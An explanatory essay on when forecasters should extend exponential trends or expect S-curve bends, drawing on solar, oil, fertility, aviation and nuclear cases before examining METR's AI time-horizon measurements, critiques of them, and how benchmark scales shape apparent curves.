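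People know more about AI than Gott's rule takes into account, such as how long data centres take to build and that investors can supply only so much money. Alexander acknowledges this. He writes that forecasters who study these inputs expect developers to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and he offers Lindy's law to readers who do not trust such forecasts. Lindy's law may also not apply to AI. Ord shows that the Lindy effect survives if the yearly risk of an ending grows as a power of time, but disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The risk of an ending might also grow exponentially for a trend that needs exponentially growing spending, although nobody has measured whether it does.

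Sandberg and colleagues warn against using Gott's rule to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. They think it can be used with caution to estimate the time of the inflection, if the forecaster knows when the process began. The difference makes sense because, even if the present is a random moment in a curve's history, the current level is not a random point between zero and the ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 climbs from 10 to 90 in a little over six doubling times and spends the rest of its history below 10 or above 90. Uncertainty about timing also produces much greater uncertainty about level. If something doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did for years, two more years of the trend multiply it by about 11 and seven more years by about 4,000.

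### Who has to justify a forecast?

Alexander argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that AI capabilities will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of how AI progress works, he writes, they should be able to state its assumptions about data-centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where earlier models went wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they do not start from Lindy's law.

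The first demand is fair, because a confident forecast of a plateau needs evidence about what will cause it, and a logistic curve fitted to data from before the inflection cannot provide that evidence. The second is weaker, because Lindy's law rests on a chosen prior and starting date, and a sceptic may reasonably choose others. It would still be hard to justify near certainty that the trend is about to end with any of these choices. Of the starting dates in the table, only 2024 makes an end within two years as likely as not.

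Both demands apply equally to someone who claims that AI will reach the alarming level. If that would take seven more years of the present trend, it has only an even chance under Alexander's rule, and anyone more confident needs a model too. Alexander's argument also does not apply to a critic who says only that the extrapolation may fail, since that critic has not forecast a plateau.

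## How have forecasts that extended a trend, or expected it to bend, turned out?

Forecasters have often expected growth to stop years before it did, and they have also predicted continued growth when it was about to stop. They made both mistakes with solar power.

### Bends forecast too early

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects future solar installations in its annual World Energy Outlook. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted these projections against actual installations and found that the agency had repeatedly projected too little, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes. In the 2018 outlook's central scenario, annual solar additions declined to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).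 The agency later reported that the world added 634 gigawatts in 2025.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey looked for the cause in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly flat additions from there. Its central scenario was not quite a forecast, because it assumed that governments would renew their existing policies without strengthening them, but Koomey still found it inconsistent. Solar panels had become 20–25% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of steady installations would have made them much cheaper, which should increase sales. However, a review of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

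The solar trend did bend in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts of new solar that year, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell at market prices, which are far below what they used to get. Growth in annual installations had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to industry figures in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's claim that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year was therefore out of date. The 2018 outlook was still much too low, since 547 gigawatts is six times the level it forecast for 2035.

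Oil forecasters had a better reason to expect a bend, because the amount of oil in the ground is finite. The geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the total amount extracted would follow an S-curve over time, which means that yearly output follows a bell shape and peaks when about half the recoverable oil is gone. In 1956 he predicted that American output would peak around 1970, and it did. Output then fell for most of the next four decades, until hydraulic fracturing opened up shale deposits and raised it past the old record in 2018.

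Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later forecasts of an imminent peak and found that production had kept rising throughout. Hubbert was right that a ceiling existed, but the amount of recoverable oil depends on prices and drilling methods, and both changed.

United Nations demographers expected falling birth rates to level off. For years, their main projection assumed that national rates would move towards 1.85 children per woman in the long run, even in countries already below that. South Korea's rate instead fell to 0.72 in 2023. It has risen a little since, so the decline may have ended, but at well under half the assumed level. Birth rates can't fall below zero, but nothing in the data showed that they had to level off at 1.85.

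### Trends extended too far

The official air speed record rose from 975 kilometres an hour in 1945 to 3,331 in 1965, doubling about every eleven years. Anyone who extended that trend in 1965 would have expected about 28,000 kilometres an hour by 2000, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The record has stood at about 3,530 since 1976. Aircraft makers also invested money in the expectation that speeds would keep rising, though more modestly. The companies behind Concorde, the supersonic airliner, originally forecast a market for about 350, but only 14 entered airline service.

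Engineers could have predicted this bend. Air heats an aircraft's skin roughly in proportion to the square of its speed, so each further gain in speed needed more expensive materials as well as more fuel. Astral Codex Ten adds that an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

The forecasts for nuclear power were less accurate. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have more than 3,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had about 350. Electricity demand in rich countries had been doubling roughly every decade, and planners assumed this would continue, but growth slowed after the oil crisis of 1973. Reactors also became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

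Farmer and Lafond made a similar extrapolation in an appendix on solar energy. Solar had grown by 42.5% a year over three decades, while the world's total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which implies a share of about 11% in 2025. Solar supplied a little over 8% of the world's electricity that year, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Since electricity accounts for roughly 40% of energy use, solar's share of all energy was probably 3% or 4%.

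They had offered the figure only as an extrapolation, to show that solar could matter soon. They contrasted it with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar had already reached half that share by 2025. After twelve years, the exponential was about three times too high, and the IEA scenario now looks too low.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

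During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people fitted S-curves to case counts. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. Reported cases passed that number the same month, and by September 2021 they were more than ten times the predicted total. The prediction failed partly because it is hard to locate a bend from early data, but also because an S-curve fitted to one wave cannot represent a second.

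The best-known warning of the pandemic is harder to judge. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow it. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and by August the United Kingdom had recorded roughly 40,000 deaths. That toll doesn't show whether the estimate was right, because people changed their behaviour and the epidemic the modellers described never took place.

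Failed exponential forecasts are hard to tally because some were warnings that led people to prevent the growth they predicted. A forecast of a plateau can also prove wrong because of its own influence, if people relax their precautions when they hear that the worst is nearly over. Forecasts don't affect lamp efficiency in this way, but they may affect quantities that depend on policy or investment.

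### Tests on many technologies at once

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often trends hold, because people remember forecasts for being badly wrong. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) instead used all 62 suitable cost records they could find, for products ranging from transistors to beer. For each record, they fitted six formulas to the data up to a past date and compared the resulting forecasts with what followed.

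Two simple formulas forecast costs well. One is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The other is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law was slightly more accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

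Moore's law and Wright's law performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a constant. If x grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

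Wright's law and Moore's law can be told apart only when production growth changes, as it now has for solar power. Total solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, to about 3,000 gigawatts, so it was doubling every two and a half years. If 600 gigawatts are added each year, the next doubling would take five years. If costs fall by 20% per doubling, Wright's law predicts that their annual decline would slow from 8 or 9% to a little over 4%, while Moore's law predicts no slowdown.

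Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts should be expected to be. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ a random shock. A bad year is never made up later, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and not from a line fitted through the whole history. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

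K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a shock and m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The shocks accumulate, which gives the τ. A mistake in estimating μ repeats every year, which gives the τ²/m and comes to dominate at long range. In real data, shocks also tended to carry over partly into the following year, which roughly doubled the squared errors.

They tested the model on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on six years of data. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, and grew roughly as the model predicted. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10% a year. The full formula gives the following ranges for their future price, in 2013 dollars.

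| Forecast for | Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The top of the model's price range for 2030 is about sixty times the bottom, with a 5% chance that solar panels will cost more than they did in 2013. Prices fell faster than the central forecast. By 2024, Chinese exporters were charging around ten cents a watt, not adjusted for inflation.

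These tests probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and a product that fails early seldom leaves such a record. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but someone in 1974 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. People who try to pick successful technologies before a long record exists do worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges that MIT Technology Review's forecasts of breakthrough technologies were poor.

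The results are also about cost. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to deviate systematically from an exponential trend, and their own solar extrapolation deviated in that way. In the earlier contest run by Sood and colleagues, assuming that the performance of the best product on sale would stay the same for five years gave better forecasts than an exponential did.

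### When to extend a trend and when to expect a bend

For a cost that has been falling steadily, extending the trend is a sound default for about a decade, provided the forecaster gives a range. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for their forecasts to err in one direction up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied. This is weak evidence of bending, because only nine of their 53 series were long enough to test a forecast twenty years ahead. The range can be wide even within the decade. In the solar example, the 95% range at five years runs from about two-fifths of the central forecast to two and a half times it.

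A limit justifies expecting a bend if the forecaster can quantify it without using the curve and the trend would reach it within the forecast period. The limit on solar energy's share met both conditions. The share cannot exceed 100%, and the trend that put it at 20% in 2027 would have taken it to 100% about five years later, so growth had to slow soon. Hubbert's successors also had a numerical limit, but it was an estimate of recoverable oil that kept rising. The UN's figure of 1.85 children per woman was an assumption about where fertility would level off, and South Korea's fertility fell far below it.

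Limits of money and infrastructure are less exact than physical ones but can still be visible in advance. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency blames the 2026 slowdown in clean energy mainly on grids that cannot carry the new power, as Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026) reports. Early in 2025, analysts at BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected 753 gigawatts of solar installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By that December they were forecasting a small fall in annual installations, to 649 gigawatts. They were right about the direction and the cause, but by November 2026 they had cut the figure to 556, as Øvrebø reports. Forecasters also disagree about what happens next, even though the cause of the slowdown is known. For 2030 the IEA expects 632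 gigawatts of installations, almost exactly the 2025 level, while the trade body SolarPower Europe expects 864.

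## Are AI capabilities still growing exponentially, or has the curve begun to bend?

Forecasters who extend an AI trend most often use METR's time horizon, a series that begins in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. By November 2026 it had not begun to level off. Its doubling time had fallen from about seven months to under four, so it was growing faster than the original exponential. But the recent values are much less certain than the older ones, because the strongest AI systems now complete most of the tasks METR built to measure them.

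### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled contractors on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. When it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times.

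Systems tend to fail more often on longer tasks. METR (2026) describes this with a logistic curve, which it fits separately to each system:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers that METR estimates for the system. On a task of length h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the faster the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about twelve hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour.

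This logistic curve describes one system at one time and can't show whether progress follows an S-curve. To study progress, METR plots the logarithm of h against each system's release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI system works. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A system with a two-hour horizon also cannot do every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

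### The series before and after the correction

METR changed its measurements twice in early 2026. In January it replaced its first set of 170 tasks with a set of 228, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. In March it corrected its curve-fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves. The penalty made every fitted curve too shallow and overstated the strongest systems' horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

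The table gives 50% horizons in minutes. The uncorrected figures come from METR, and the corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| System | Released | First task set | Second task set, before correction | Second task set, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | |
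| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | about 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | 719 |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days on either set of tasks, though METR had to keep the first-set values for the oldest models. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the first set and 131 on the second. Among those released since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days. These figures predate the correction, but it changes them little. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and two years of growth at the 89-day rate contain about eight doublings, so the doubling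 time rises by only a few days.

The choice of tasks matters more. GPT-4's horizon is 35% shorter on the second set than on the first, and GPT-5's is 55% longer, which makes the growth between them look faster. But growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run trend on both sets. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and their horizons kept growing quickly, so the acceleration doesn't seem to come from the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

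### The case for a bend

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the first-set horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's date.

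The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's height at the inflection. METR's values nearest the inflection were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July 2025, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Their second model offers a reason for the shape. Until about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. From September 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, they also released models that they had trained to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues multiply the two contributions:

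horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper was written.

Multiplying S-curves can produce a long run of seemingly exponential growth, because the product of two exponentials is another exponential with a higher rate. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of k equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly as e^(kx) before the first inflection, where x is time. Each curve soon stops contributing to growth after its inflection, which lowers the growth rate by 1. With two curves, the product grows roughly as e^(2x), then as e^x, and then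 levels off.

A new breakthrough adds another factor to the product. This is close to Kurzweil's account of one computing technique taking over from another, but Kurzweil expected the next technique to arrive, while Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that it will. They leave experts in the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, does not forecast a plateau. It calls continued exponential growth plausible, and its stated aim is to show how fragile forecasts of that growth are. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. The body of the preprint defends only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out a plateau from these data.

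### How good is the fit?

Ge and colleagues judged each curve by its mean squared error in minutes. A smaller error means a closer fit to METR's 15 values.

| Curve | What the fitting aimed to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
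| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimize this error. The product of two exponentials, in the last row, shows how much that matters. With γ₂ close to zero, it becomes an ordinary exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. It did eight times worse because it was fitted to a different objective.

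Measuring errors in minutes also lets the newest models dominate the fit. A logistic curve with an inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 200 minutes, drawn through METR's value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. METR measured more than five minutes, about fifty times as long, yet in minutes this error is smaller than a 4% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error by a factor of fifty counts equally for any model. Both scales are valid, but testing whether growth has been exponential requires comparing ratios, and the S-curve gets the early ratios badly wrong.

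All five errors were measured on the same data that the researchers used for fitting, and the S-curve has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and also that their comparison across fitting methods is unfair. METR had rejected a logistic trend because it saw no sign of slowing, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found the same problem with early fits in general.

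### What later models did to the projected ceiling

METR added a result above the 200-minute ceiling to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the first set of tasks, but the 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the ceiling much harder to defend. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model has a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR measured the model on the second set of tasks, which gave GPT-5 a horizon 55% longer than the first set did. Allowing for this difference raises the ceiling to a little over five hours.

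When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. A rough allowance for errors in the task lengths lowered it further, to between five and six hours. Opus 4.6 therefore only just reached the ceiling under all the least favourable assumptions together. The central estimates put it at more than twice the ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview higher still.

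Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in a list of cases where people had predicted too early that a trend would level off into an S-curve, ahead of the UN's birth-rate projections and the forecasts of solar power. The criticism is fair to the single S-curve but harsh on the researchers, who offered that curve as one possibility among several.

The model that multiplies two S-curves took longer to test because, according to Ge and colleagues, it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about six hours that July. In the model, reasoning ability has by then reached half its ceiling, so it can at most double the horizon. Base ability passed its halfway point in 2024, so it can contribute less than another doubling. On these assumptions, the horizon cannot exceed about 25 hours.

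By November 2026, the leading AI systems could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is beyond the limit of the multiplied S-curve model, although METR measured it with a new set of tasks. A revised model with a later inflection for reasoning, or with a third factor, could still fit the data. Multiplied S-curves therefore remain a possible explanation of AI progress, but the ceiling estimated from the 2025 data was too low.

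The long-run exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend of 2019 to 2025 would bring the 50% horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth seemed to have sped up, she set her own median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of a working week in November is close to the top of her range and about twice what the old trend implied.

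### Which accelerating curve?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided in-sample comparison by testing how well each curve predicts models it has not seen. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, on the second set of tasks
- an index of several mathematics tests
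- an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight shapes to the data up to a certain date and used them to predict the results of later models. They then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the process. They judged each shape mainly by its average error on models released within the following six months. The slowest shape was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. For METR's horizon, a straight line on the logarithmic scale already means exponential growth, so acceleration there means growth faster than exponential.

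Three of the four measures showed acceleration. The best predictor across these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch notes that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation while a model works on its answer.

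Epoch AI could not single out one accelerating curve. When it tested the rankings by leaving out individual models or short stretches of data, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of straight lines. The choice affects forecasts, because two straight lines mean that the pace changed once and has been steady since, while a quadratic or a hyperbola means that it will keep rising. A forecaster in early 2024 also could not have used the pair of lines, since the first reasoning model did not exist yet.

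On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. This may explain why reasoning models brought no speed-up there. But the index covers only about a year before those models appeared, so a modest change in pace would be hard to detect.

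None of Epoch's eight shapes is an S-curve, so Epoch did not test directly for a ceiling, although one shape, a line that can change slope once, could have picked up a slowdown. Epoch's result is still hard to reconcile with a logistic curve that passed its inflection point in June 2025. At the inflection point, a logistic quantity's proportional growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, but METR's horizon was growing faster than before.

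Ge et al. and Epoch agree that reasoning models changed the trend. They disagree about whether the steeper trend is close to a limit, and data from well below a limit can't settle that.

### Measuring the strongest models

By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the second set of tasks nearly saturated. No task in that set is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that are eight hours or longer. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, there are few results for estimating the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve.

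When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon with every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success, the horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The model's record had improved, but the fitted curve had become steeper. A series this sensitive could hide a moderate slowdown or a further acceleration among the strongest models.

METR released new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Growth is still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish a week-long task.

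The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show how fast the models are improving at such work.

Public models may also lag behind the trend. Earlier that month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company, including unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

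This result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. METR itself cautions, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

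The writer Ramez Naam argues that all these curves overstate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He writes that this length grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

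Agents at OpenAI have still improved quickly on harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their October rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore at least doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

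## Does the choice of measure decide which curve appears?

METR's chart of time horizons climbs ever more steeply on a linear axis. Epoch AI's chart of ECI scores, which covers many of the same AI systems, rises in a fairly straight line. The first chart alone might lead a reader to expect an upheaval within a few years, and the second alone might suggest gradual improvement. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

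### What a curve needs from its scale

A quantity can double only if it has a true zero, as money, length and time do. Temperature in Celsius has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10° to 20° is as large as the rise from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. A trend on such a scale can be straight or curved, but "doubling" has no meaning. Many test results give only a ranking. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in maths and another scores 4, the first is probably better at the subject, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better.

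If a scale only ranks values, the shape of a trend on it is meaningless. Suppose y(t) is a measured series that keeps rising and f(t) is any other rising curve. Relabelling the vertical axis so that each value y(t) becomes f(t) keeps the values in the same order but can turn a straight line into an exponential or an S-curve.

An invented example shows how ordinary tests do this. Suppose a broad test has tasks spread evenly over 20 doublings in length, from about one second of human time to about 270 hours. A system with time horizon h completes a task of length t with probability σ(log₂h − log₂t), a version of METR's formula. Each doubling of the horizon then adds 5 percentage points to the broad score. A narrow test contains only 16-minute tasks. Developers release one system a year, and each scores 5 points higher than the last on the broad test.

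| Year | Broad test | Time horizon | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1 minute | 2% |
| 1 | 35% | 2 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 8 minutes | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 32 minutes | 73% |
| 6 | 60% | 64 minutes | 88% |
| 7 | 65% | 128 minutes | 95% |
| 8 | 70% | 256 minutes | 98% |

The broad score follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and the narrow score follows an S-curve. The narrow score rose by 23 points in year 5 but by only 3 in year 8, so a commentator who followed only that test would report in year 8 that progress had almost stopped.

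### Why benchmark scores flatten

Most AI benchmarks resemble the narrow test. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein says that models usually do badly at first, developers improve them, and scores eventually saturate, either at 100% or at a lower "noise ceiling" if some questions contain errors. There can also be a floor, because a model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25%.

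*a benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that responds only to abilities close to the difficulty of its questions. A benchmark's designers can cover a wider range of abilities by varying the difficulty, but unless they add questions, there are fewer at each level and the results become noisier.

We should therefore expect benchmark scores to follow an S-curve however ability is growing, so this shape is poor evidence that AI is levelling off. A score that stalls at 60% on a sound test would be better evidence, because the score would still have room to rise.

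### How the ECI sets its intervals

Epoch AI built the ECI to get round saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them, and it assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores at once. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

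Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does stretching the scale, if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which the original paper placed at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore has no true zero, and it is not meaningful to ask whether it is growing exponentially.

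The scale might still have equal steps. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls it linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. But the size of the steps depends on the logistic function σ, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. They expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a benchmark's range and to level off smoothly at both ends. Other functions also have this shape. In the invented example, the logistic function converts the narrow scores back into equal yearly gains because the same function produced them. A function based on the bell curve, once used for chess ratings, would make the yearly gain rise from 0.43 units in the first year to 0.62 in the fourth and fifth, then fall.

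Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits Epoch's data about as well as the logistic function. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad trend would look much the same. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

The claim of equal impressiveness fits poorly with Ho and colleagues' original index, in which the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on the older models might explain the mismatch, or that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's reactions. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the assumptions of the index's statistical model and need not match anyone's sense of progress.

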